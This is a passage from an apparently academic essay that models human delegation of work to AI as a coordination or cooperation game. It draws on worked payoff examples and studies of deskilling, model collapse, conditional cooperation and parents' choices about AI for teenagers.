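Skyrms argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma and too little to the stag hunt. He sees forming or reforming a society as a stag hunt. The old arrangement must be stable, or people would easily leave it, and the new one must be stable too, or it would not last. But he is pessimistic about getting from one to the other. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunting has the highest payoff, so a population that copies success keeps hunting hare. Even if people occasionally switch at random, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant state, which in his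 example is hare hunting. People in laboratory stag hunts, however, sometimes take the risk of hunting stag. If delegation to AI is an assurance game, a profession that still has its skills is therefore in a better position than one that has already lost them.

### Falling behind

Some people delegate mainly to avoid falling behind. Suppose a student who has AI write her essays loses practice that she values at 2. If her classmates all write their own, having better essays than theirs is worth 1 to her. If they all use AI, writing her own leaves her behind and costs her 4. When a share x of her classmates use AI, her gain from delegating is

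(1 − x) + 4x − 2 = 3x − 1.

Delegating leaves the student worse off than writing her own essays until a third of the class delegates. She would rather write her own, and would do so in a class where most others did.

The result holds only if she dislikes falling behind more than she enjoys getting ahead. If getting ahead were also worth 4, the gain would be 2 at every x, and she would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A scholarship for the best essay pushes students toward the dilemma. A pass mark based on the class's usual standard pushes them toward the assurance game, because a student gains little by exceeding it and loses a lot by missing it. Researchers could separate the two motives by asking people what they would choose if nobody around them used AI, as they have asked parents about their children's classmates.

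### Deadlines, fees and demand

A similar pressure can come from customers. Suppose an audit takes six weeks with full human checking and three without. While most firms check fully, clients plan for six weeks, and a firm that finishes early gains little. Once most firms deliver in three weeks, clients plan for three, and a firm that still needs six loses the contract. Inside a firm, managers may raise workloads once most staff stop checking everything, until an employee who still does can no longer finish.

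Falling fees alone do not have this effect. If competition cuts the fee for every audit by $10,000, a firm that checks and a firm that doesn't both lose $10,000 per audit, and the gain from delegating stays the same. Lower fees favor delegation only if firms that check lose more than firms that don't, for instance because clients stop paying extra for human checking.

Falling demand can hurt firms that keep their workers more than firms that dismiss some of them. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a local service economy in which each firm either keeps a full team that works with AI or dismisses part of the team and pays for AI by use. A full team earns more from each extra dollar of demand, because people customize the work, verify it and answer for it. But the firm must pay the team even when business is slow. As in the layoff model, the wages firms pay support the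 demand they all share, though here no single firm is large enough to affect it.

A simplified version with invented figures and fixed wages shows how this works. A full team costs each firm 100. Workers spend 80% of their wages locally, and other customers spend 120 per firm, so demand per firm is 200 when all firms keep their teams. Before wages, a firm with a full team earns 0.30 more per dollar of demand than an automated firm, or 60 in total. If AI can replace 55% of the team, automating saves only 55, so a firm does better to keep its team. If all the others automate, local wages fall to 45 per firm and demand falls to 156. Keeping a full team then earns the firm only 46.8 more, so it does better to automate.

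| Share of the team that AI can replace | Wages saved by automating | Extra earnings from a full team if all others keep theirs | Extra earnings if all others automate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 50.4 | Keep, whatever others do |
| 55% | 55 | 60 | 46.8 | Do as the others do |
| 70% | 70 | 60 | 43.2 | Automate, whatever others do |

The top row describes what Skyrms calls a Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is best for each party whatever the others do. Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff trap belongs with the bottom row. Banerjee and Wang treat it as the case in which lost wages reduce demand too little to change any firm's choice.

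They also let wages fall as firms automate, which makes teams cheaper to rebuild. Two equilibria are still possible, but over a narrower range. In their illustration, which uses revenue and payroll figures from American professional services, keeping the team is the only equilibrium for AI with low or medium autonomy. A highly autonomous use of AI produces a coordination game, and an even more autonomous use makes automation the dominant strategy. So as AI improves, an industry could start with no problem, pass through an assurance game and end in a prisoner's dilemma. But like the layoff model, this one concerns payroll, not competence.

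Expectations can matter even before many firms have automated. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm can reorganize only from time to time, so it has to guess what demand will be until its next chance. From some starting points, assurance can decide the outcome, because firms with the same costs and workforce will either automate or rebuild their teams, whichever they expect later firms to do.

### Errors that pass between partners

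Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms deciding whether to pay for protection against a risk that also depends on what other firms do. In their leading example, an airline that screens its own bags may still take on a dangerous bag from another airline. When the firms are identical, a wide range of costs and risks produces two equilibria, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

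The same can happen when organizations share work. Suppose four audit firms each examine one part of a multinational company, and a serious error in any part discredits the whole audit and costs each firm 100. A part that nobody has checked has a 20% chance of containing such an error. Checking a part removes that risk and costs 15.

| Partners that do not check | Expected loss that a firm avoids by checking | Gain from delegating |
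|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −5 |
| 1 | 16 | −1 |
| 2 | 12.8 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | +4.8 |

Checking saves a firm less when its partners don't check, because a partner's error may already have discredited the audit, in which case the firm's own error does no further damage. When all four firms check, each pays 15. When none does, each expects to lose 59, but a firm that started checking alone would expect to lose even more.

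Brookings' *Interdependent Security* adds that one company in a strategic position may lead all the others to follow. In the four-firm example, two firms must commit to checking before the others follow. Each of the others then has at most one partner that doesn't check, so it prefers to check as well.

The example works only if a single error ruins the whole. If each error did separate damage, checking would save 20 whatever the partners did. And if one firm could catch its partners' errors as well as its own, its checking would be worth most when nobody else checked, which is the opposite of an assurance game.

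### Skills that need other people

People usually learn a skill from someone who already has it, and because an employer will pay for it. Suppose a trainee accountant can spend two years learning to audit by hand, at a cost of 20, and that employers who have not delegated auditing to AI will pay her 50 more over her career for the skill. If a share x of employers have delegated, and she is equally likely to work for any of them, she gains 20 − 50(1 − x), or 50x − 30, on average by skipping the training. She is therefore better off training if fewer than 60% of employers have delegated. Employers also depend on trainees, since a firm can keep a checking department only if enough people have learned to check.

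Losing a skill can also make people reluctant to return to working without AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a game in which people choose between working alone and working with AI, and their skills grow with practice and fade with disuse. Fading skills can give the population two stable states and lock it into widespread use of AI. But two stable states don't by themselves make an assurance game. Someone who can no longer write a report unaided may keep using AI even if everyone else stops, because of her own lost skill rather than what others do. Assurance that others wouldn't delegate could have kept her from starting, but it might not get her to stop.

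A shrinking stock of shared knowledge can make delegating to AI more or less attractive. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) appraises a model in which people who make the effort to learn something also add to a common stock of knowledge. AI answers their immediate questions without adding to the stock, so effort falls and the stock shrinks. According to the paper, the stock collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties can sustain the effort. If learning becomes harder as the stock shrinks, people have less reason to keep their skills when others give them up. But AI draws on the same stock, so its answers get worse too, which makes delegating less attractive as it spreads. This mechanism supports an assurance game only if the shrinking stock harms human learning more than it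 harms AI.

### Conditional cooperators

A game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma can be an assurance game for people who dislike taking advantage of others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested for such preferences with 44 students at the University of Zurich. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group gained 0.6. A student who cared only about money would therefore give nothing.

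Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters then applied one randomly chosen member's table, so the answers had real costs. They ran the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

| Type | Students | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Gave more when the others gave more |
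| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Gave nothing, whatever the others gave |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Gave more as the others gave up to about 10 tokens, then less |
| Other | 3 (7%) | Followed none of these patterns |

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants in total. It found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave substantial amounts regardless of what others gave. So the general pattern isn't limited to the 44 students in Zurich, though none of the participants were deciding whether to delegate their work to AI.

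In the audit firms' prisoner's dilemma, the gain from delegating was 1 + 2x. Suppose a firm's partners would feel guilty about exploiting competitors who keep their checkers. The guilt is worth 3 million when all the others keep, and it shrinks in proportion as they delegate. The gain becomes

1 + 2x − 3(1 − x) = 5x − 2,

exactly as in the assurance game, with a tipping share of 40%. If 30% of firms delegate regardless, like the free riders in Zurich, the rest still prefer to keep. But if the guilt is worth only 2 million, the gain is 4x − 1 and the tipping share is 25%. The same 30% is then enough to make everyone else delegate.

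Conditional cooperation can also decline gradually. Only four of the Zurich students matched the others' contributions exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline of contributions in such experiments to this preference for giving less than others. Even exact matching fails if one member never gives. If three people in a group of four each start by giving 12 tokens and then match the average of the other members' previous contributions, while the fourth gives nothing, their contributions fall from 12 to 8, then to 5.3 and 3.6. Human checking could shrink in the same way if firms that recheck a fifth of their files cut back to match competitors that recheck a tenth. An all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to run a training college, leaves less room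 for gradual decline.

### The repeated game

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even among firms that care only about profit. Suppose two audit firms face the dilemma's payoffs (T = 11, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 3) every year, and each values next year's profit at half of this year's, a discount factor of 0.5. Each firm can either delegate every year or keep until the other firm delegates and then delegate every year after that.

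If both firms follow the conditional plan, each earns 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If one firm follows it and the other always delegates, the first gets 3 in the first year and 6 a year after that, for a discounted total of 9. The constant delegator gets 11 and then 6 a year, for a discounted total of 17. If both always delegate, each gets 12.

| A firm's own plan | The other keeps until someone delegates | The other always delegates |
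|---|---|---|
| Keep until someone delegates | 20 | 9 |
| Always delegate | 17 | 12 |

These payoffs make a stag hunt because each firm does best by matching the other's plan. If the other firm follows the conditional plan, doing the same yields 20 rather than 17, and if the other always delegates, doing the same yields 12 rather than 9. A firm should choose the conditional plan if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Skyrms turns a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 into a stag hunt in the same way, and traces the idea to Hobbes and Hume. With his payoffs, the chance of another round must be above 50% for the repeated game to be a stag hunt. The audit firms need a discount factor of only 0.2, because a firm that delegates first gains 1 that year and loses 4 every year after.

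The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that most real prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts because they are repeated. It adds that repeated games can have several equilibria and that the players may disagree about which is best. For example, audit firms might all want some human checking, but large firms might want every firm to recheck a fifth of its files, while small firms want a twentieth.

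Repetition helps only if firms find out soon enough that a competitor has delegated. If discovery takes two years, the delegator earns 19.5, still less than 20. If it takes three years, the delegator earns 20.75, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied went seven years without noticing its own loss of skill, so its competitors could hardly have noticed sooner. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing can turn from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt because countries deal with each other repeatedly and can see the fish disappearing, but that a race to build artificial general intelligence may offer neither condition. Everyday delegation involves repeated choices, but the damage is often hard to see.

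### Large groups and people who delegate regardless

In a large, anonymous population, nobody sees whether a particular person stays competent, and one person's choice hardly changes the total. Hammond considers whether people would cooperate if they valued cooperation more when everyone took part. He argues that each person has a negligible effect on the share who cooperate, so defecting may well remain the dominant strategy unless the payoff jumps when cooperation becomes universal.

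This is a strong objection to keeping competence in order to influence others, but it doesn't apply to people who already benefit from keeping it, given what others are doing. The trainee accountant has reason to study if she expects most employers to pay for the skill, even if nobody sees her studying and she has no effect on the profession. The same is true of the student who fears falling behind and of the firm whose clients set deadlines by the usual pace. These mechanisms can work among thousands of strangers, provided that people can estimate reasonably well what most others do.

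The spread of errors is a weaker basis for assurance in large groups. In the four-firm example, a firm checks only if at most one partner fails to check. If 200 firms contributed to one audit on the same terms, two careless partners would still be enough to make checking not worthwhile, so the tipping share of careless partners would be about 1%. This mechanism suits small groups of partners who can choose each other.

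Anonymity weakens the effect of repetition most, because firms can't respond to what they can't see, as Falk and Tsoukalas point out about automation. It also weakens Runge's argument that people who break rules for profit or for fun would lose their reputation. That loss may deter a herder whose neighbors can count his cattle, or a member of the small teams for which Hila assumes an assurance game, but not someone whose use of AI nobody can detect. People can feel guilty even when nobody is watching, and half the Zurich students cooperated conditionally in a game they would never repeat. Even so, Fischbacher and colleagues expected free riding to be pervasive in anonymous groups, because conditional cooperators respond to the free riders among them.

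Guilt, like the audit owners' pride in their checkers, is a poor safeguard in a competitive market because firms without it earn more and can outgrow the rest. Guilt may work better among students or colleagues who can't drive each other out of business. In the assurance game, clients penalize a firm that gives up checking, so delegators don't earn more while the share of firms delegating is below the tipping point. If 30% of firms delegate regardless, a firm that keeps its checkers earns 7.9 million and one that delegates earns 7.4 million.

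Differences in people's tipping shares also matter. Suppose that one of 100 firms delegates regardless, another delegates once one firm has, another once two have, and so on up to a firm that waits for the other 99. All 100 end up delegating, although the average firm would have waited until about half the others had delegated. But if the firm that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, delegation stops at a single firm. So surveys or experiments that report only an average willingness to keep competence could miss the differences that decide the outcome.

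Keepers may also be able to protect themselves by choosing whom they deal with. Skyrms describes a model, developed with Robin Pemantle, in which members of a small group learn from experience whom to hunt with. Stag hunters end up hunting together and prosper. If members change partners quickly and occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually start hunting stag. If members instead choose the best response to the last partner they met, the stag hunters and hare hunters split into two groups that never deal with each other. A profession could divide in the same way, with some firms, clients and trainees maintaining the skill among themselves while the rest delegate.

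## The case that it is neither game

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game both assume that universal keeping is better for everyone than universal delegation (R > P) and that a lone keeper would gain by delegating too (P > S). If the first assumption is false, mass delegation may be an improvement. If the second is false, delegation may stop spreading before it becomes universal, as in a snowdrift game. Both games also treat the parties as alike, although some may gain from mass delegation while others lose.

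### Delegation that benefits everyone

Suppose that in the audit firms' prisoner's dilemma, the AI catches more errors than human checkers did, which raises P from 6 million to 12 million. Whatever its competitors do, a firm still does best by delegating, but every firm now earns 12 million, up from 10 million when all kept their checkers. Accountants may forget how to trace entries by hand, but this would leave investors no worse off.

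Delegation can even help people who don't delegate. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player knew only what the chips were worth to them. Every group played three games. In one, an AI advisor suggested offers; in another, an AI coach commented on the player's own offers; in the third, an AI delegate could bargain in the player's place. Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. Players who bargained unassisted in that game also gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed better trades than people did. Yet 44% of players preferred the advisor and only 19% the delegate. People in this experiment probably delegated too little for the group's good, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would delegate too much. But a game of nine turns is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the experiment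 measured the benefits of delegation but not this harm.

### What AI use does to skill

In the fall of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in an experiment on learning mathematics with AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that some classes used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, others used GPT Tutor, and the rest had only their notes and textbook. GPT Tutor had instructions to protect learning, along with the teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practiced on set problems and took an exam on similar problems without help.

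Compared with notes and a textbook alone, GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and lowered exam grades by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127% and left exam grades about the same. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and its answers were right only about half the time. But Bastani and colleagues concluded that its mistakes mattered less than students' use of it as a "crutch". The students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Each could have made that error alone, so it does not by itself create a collective problem.

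An experiment with American undergraduates found the opposite effect on average. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in a randomly chosen half of the sessions could use any AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students without access averaged 56.3%, and access added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. On a new test without AI a week later, students who had had access were still 5.1 points ahead, which was again 0.27 standard deviations because scores were less spread out. Students with access broke the test's rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the immediate gain.

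The two experiments conflict less than their averages appear to, because students can use AI without delegating to it. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the students' chat logs. About half of those who used AI mainly worked with it, for example by asking it to explain concepts ("augmentation"), and about a third had it do the work for them ("automation"). The table compares each group with students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations.

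| Outcome | Augmentation users | Automation users |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay written with AI available | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay written a week later without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |

Automation users wrote much better essays while they had AI, but the advantage disappeared when they lost it. The second-week differences are uncertain, since none is statistically significant at the 5% level. Students also chose how to use AI, so the augmentation users may have been keener to learn in the first place. Still, the pattern fits the contrast between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, which Bastani and colleagues assigned at random. It also fits the 13 experiments that Contractor and Reyes compared, where the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses occurred mostly where AI could do the practice for learners, and gains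 mostly where it coached them.

Students in the Middlebury laboratory had little else to do, and those with AI spent as long on the task as those without. In ordinary coursework, many students use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread use will raise learning overall. They cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that produces learning.

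Even a few minutes of delegation can affect how people work afterward. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, 585 adults worked on fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5, and then attempted three more without it. Those who had used the AI condition solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so part of the drop may reflect lost patience rather than lost ability.

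*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who requested AI help did worse once it was removed, but the amount of reasoning they had done themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a remedy that tells users what their recent use of the AI means for their own practice, without changing the AI itself. This feedback reduced their reliance on the AI and supported their later performance without it.

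All these people were learning or practicing for minutes or weeks. Whether experts lose a skill they already have is a separate question. The most cited evidence on it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the main type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. But the patients in the two periods differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects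 what they find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
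|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a modest loss, but hardly with one as large as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so their attention may have slackened only while they expected its help. Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with the software. A doctor who uses it still watches the screen and decides what to remove, and so delegates much less than someone who accepts a finished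 audit.

Evidence from other workplaces is thinner. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of research on deskilling, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they had used it passively. They were also not significantly faster. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, some junior staff feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI. Another recruiter, however, had learned from ChatGPT's explanations of the formulas it wrote. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites aviation as the best-established precedent. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

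The evidence therefore supports the no-dilemma reading for people who use AI to explain, hint or draw attention to something. It counts against that reading for people who let AI do the practice they would have learned from. No controlled trial has yet shown a lasting loss from today's AI among established experts, though nobody has followed experts through years of full delegation.

### When lost skill matters

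A profession could lose its skill and still be better off, provided that it seldom needs the skill. Suppose that the audit firms' universal delegation pays each firm 12 million in an ordinary year, but that in some years the AI systems share a flaw that nobody can catch, and each firm loses 48 million. If the yearly chance of such a failure is q, the average payoff is

P = 12(1 − q) − 48q = 12 − 60q.

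This exceeds the 10 from universal keeping only if q is below 1 in 30. If q is 1 in 10, P is 6, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. A profession would still have about a 35% chance of getting through its first ten years of delegation without a failure, and during those years delegation would look like a pure gain. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to rely less on autopilot. It wanted them to keep skills they would need only when the autopilot failed.

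### AI that gets worse as more people use it

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) derive a snowdrift game from model collapse, a possible weakness of AI. When developers train new models on the output of older ones, the new models can become less accurate and less varied. The more work people give to AI, the more of its output enters later training data.

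In their model, pairs of people make joint products, such as a report or a scientific paper. Each person does a share of the work by hand, has AI do it, or does nothing. A share done by hand costs the worker c_h and adds b/2 to the payoff of each partner. A share done by AI costs only c_a and adds a/2 to each. AI work starts out as good as human work, but its value falls as the share of people using AI, x, rises:

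a = b − mx.

The number m measures how severe the collapse is. A person gets the same benefit from a partner's work either way, so the gain from delegating depends only on the person's own share of the work:

(a/2 − c_a) − (b/2 − c_h) = (c_h − c_a) − mx/2.

The first part is the effort saved, and the second is the delegator's half of the loss in quality. The partner bears the other half.

This example covers tasks that people would do even without AI, which requires b/2 to exceed c_h. If b is 4.5, c_h is 2 and c_a is 1.5, the gain from delegating is 0.5 − mx/2. The table shows three values of m.

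| m | All keep (R) | One delegates alone (T) | All delegate (P) | One keeps alone (S) | Share that delegates in the end | Payoff in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 100% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 2.25 |

When m is below 0.5, everyone delegates and everyone is better off than without AI, so there is no dilemma. Between 0.5 and 1, each person still gains by delegating whatever others do, but when everyone delegates, the loss in quality outweighs the effort saved, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, the gain from delegating reaches zero when a share 1/m of people delegate, and the population settles on a mixture of people who delegate and people who don't.

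Baumann and colleagues prove that this mixture always leaves people worse off than if AI had never existed. With m at 2 and half the people delegating, AI work is worth 1 less than human work. A delegator saves 0.5 in effort but bears half of that loss, so delegating brings no net gain. The partner bears the other half. Because half the people impose this loss of 0.5 on a partner, the average payoff falls by 0.25, from 2.5 to 2.25. The average payoff would be highest if 12.5% of people delegated, a quarter of the actual share.

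In the same model, delegation makes everyone better off on tasks that people would not do without AI. If b is 3.5, a worker gets back only 1.75 for an effort of 2, so nobody works and everyone gets nothing. With AI and an m of 0.4, everyone delegates and gets 1.6. Baumann and colleagues give automated transcription as an example.

Out of habit, people can extend delegation from such chores to tasks where it does harm. Baumann and colleagues also consider the extreme case of people who handle both kinds of task in the same way. In their numerical example, when people spend all their time on the valuable task, 40% use AI, and the average payoff is 1.88, compared with 2 without it. When chores take up about 56% of their time, everyone uses AI for everything, and the payoff is 0.8, compared with 1.55 without AI. If chores take up more than 62.5%, AI becomes beneficial again, because people with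 such rigid habits would stop working without it.

No choice of m can make this model an assurance game, because the gain from delegating starts above zero and falls as others delegate, whereas an assurance game requires a gain that starts below zero and rises. But this follows from assuming that AI work is as good as human work at first and that people never lose their skills. Suppose instead that AI work starts out worth 1.2 less than human work and then loses up to 0.4 as delegation spreads, while human work loses up to 1.4 because people have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from. With the same costs, the gain becomes 0.5x − 0.1, which gives an assurance game with a tipping share of 20%.

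The size of m is also uncertain. Baumann and colleagues note that AI-written text is already common in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. AI systems have kept improving anyway, so any damage from this text has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources. Developers can also filter their training data, and a private audit file may never enter it. The model fits public writing and research better than work that stays inside a firm.

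### Scarce human skill

Delegation could also limit itself by making human skill scarce. In the audit firms' prisoner's dilemma, a lone keeper earned 3. Suppose instead that clients would pay so much for the last human check that the lone keeper earned 8. If x is the share of firms that delegate, keeping then pays 10 − 2x and delegating pays 11 − 5x, so the gain from delegating is 1 − 3x. The market settles with a third of the firms delegating, which leaves the profession with most of its checkers. Every firm earns about 9.3, a little less than the 10 it would earn if all kept but far more than the 6 it would earn if all delegated.

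Skilled people might command such a price because they can take over when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI already outperforms its worker. Keeping the worker involved reduces output now, but practice preserves a skill that the firm may need as a fallback and that is valuable to the worker in the labor market. If few firms preserved the skill, those that did could charge more for it when AI failed.

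This argument has to be weighed against the case of the trainee accountant, who had less reason to learn auditing as more employers delegated. Scarcity helps her only if the number of people with the skill falls faster than the demand for it. If half the employers stop wanting the skill while three quarters of the people who have it leave the profession, those who remain are in a stronger position, but they are in a weaker one if the proportions are reversed. Clients must also be able to tell a real check from a mere signature. A high price restores a skill only while someone can still teach it, so if delegation goes too far before prices rise, there may be nobody left to respond to them.

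### Winners and losers

So far, all parties have had the same payoffs. Suppose instead that a profession has 60 high-volume firms, whose clients want cheap routine audits, and 40 specialists, whose clients pay for judgment. Each firm earns 10 when all keep their checkers. When all delegate, a high-volume firm earns 13 and a specialist earns 4. The high-volume firms prefer that everyone delegate and the specialists prefer that everyone keep their checkers, so no outcome is best for all of them. They are in conflict over who gets what, even though it looks like a failure to cooperate.

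Such conflicts can also arise within a firm. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the firm pays to keep its worker in practice, but a worker who leaves takes the skill with them, so the firm may want to preserve less of it than the worker does. A partner who will retire in five years can collect the savings from not training juniors and leave before the firm runs short of experienced staff. In Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, by contrast, owners and workers both end up poorer.

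Students may also differ in what they gain from AI. Bastani and colleagues found that both AI programs narrowed the gap in grades between weak and strong students during practice but not in the exam. Weak students therefore have more to gain than strong ones from a school that grades work done with AI, and strong students may lose their lead. But weak students may gain less in learning. At Middlebury, AI access raised the first test score by only about 0.05 standard deviations among students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission tests, but by 0.40 among those in the third quarter by admission tests. Those subgroups were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

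A vote would help distinguish this reading from the others. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, everyone would vote for a rule requiring restraint, as with the hockey helmets. If there were no dilemma, everyone would vote against it. In the divided profession, the 40 specialists would vote for it and the 60 high-volume firms against. A narrow result either way would suggest a conflict of interests, provided the voters understood the consequences.

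### Assurance and enforcement under each reading

If there is no dilemma, neither assurance nor enforcement helps. With m at 0.4, people delegate even when they are certain that others won't, so assurance changes nothing, and a ban would lower everyone's payoff from 2.6 to 2.5. Better tools would help more, as GPT Tutor did for the Turkish students.

Assuring people that others will hold back backfires in a snowdrift game, because people gain more from delegating when fewer others do it. With m at 2, someone who believes that half the population delegates gains nothing by delegating too. If a campaign persuades her that everyone else is holding back, her expected gain from delegating rises to 0.5, so she delegates. Enforcement can help, but a ban goes too far. A tax of 0.375 on each delegated task would cut the share of delegators from 50% to the ideal 12.5%. If the government returned the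 revenue equally to everyone, the average payoff would be 2.53, compared with 2.5 under a ban and 2.25 with no policy.

Baumann and colleagues also propose labeling AI-generated content and keeping it out of training data, which would reduce m. In their model, a partial reduction could leave people worse off. Reducing m from 2 to 1 would make AI more attractive, raise the share of delegators from 50% to 100% and lower the payoff from 2.25 to 2. People would benefit from the policy only if it brought m below 0.75.

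In the divided profession, assurance would not move the high-volume firms, because they prefer to delegate even when they trust everyone else to keep their checkers. Enforcement would impose the specialists' preference on them. Compensation is an alternative, since universal delegation loses the specialists 240 million and gains the others only 180 million. Each specialist could pay 5 million into a fund that gave each high-volume firm about 3.3 million for keeping its checkers, and both sides would be better off than under universal delegation. If a specialist instead earned 6 million when all delegated, the specialists would lose only 160 million. Each high-volume firm could then pay 2.8 million to compensate them, which would leave every firm with 10.2 million, and delegation would benefit everyone. Either bargain would need enforcement, since a firm could accept the money and delegate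 anyway in the first, or delegate and refuse to pay in the second.

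## Would people hold back if others did?

A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game differ in what people do when nobody else delegates. Few people are still in that position with AI, so researchers have to ask them to imagine it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, where they measured how much parents would give up for an AI subscription for their teenager, depending on how many other teenagers used AI. That working paper describes four experiments, and the journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), describes eight.

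### What parents would pay

The researchers recruited parents of 13- to 18-year-olds through Prolific, an online platform for research studies.

| Experiment (2025) | Parents | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March–April) | 993 in the US | Peer use of 20, 40, 60 and 80%; all parents read about AI's benefits and about half also read about its risks | Willingness to pay, support for a ban |
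| 2 (March–April) | 999 in the US, UK and Canada | The same four levels; about half the parents read about risks and the rest read nothing | Willingness to pay, support for a ban |
| 3 (June) | 200 in the US, UK and Canada | Imagined peer use of 20% or 80% | Support for a ban |
| 4 (October) | 674 in the US | Reported peer use of 40% or 80% in the parent's state | Support for a ban, views of the AI's quality and of which skills matter |

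The prize in the first two experiments was three months of Claude Pro, a paid AI plan, worth $60 in total. Each parent stated the most money they would give up to get it. One in every 100 participants then won either the plan or a cash bonus of random size. Winners whose stated amount exceeded the bonus got the plan, and the other winners got the cash. Under this rule, parents do best by stating what the plan is really worth to them. A parent who values it at $25 but states $40 could get the plan when the bonus was $30, and one who states $10 could get $15 in cash instead of the plan. About half the parents failed a question about the rule and could not continue.

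Each parent gave four amounts, each for a different possible share of other teenagers in their state using AI. The researchers told the parents that only the amount for the share closest to the true one would count.

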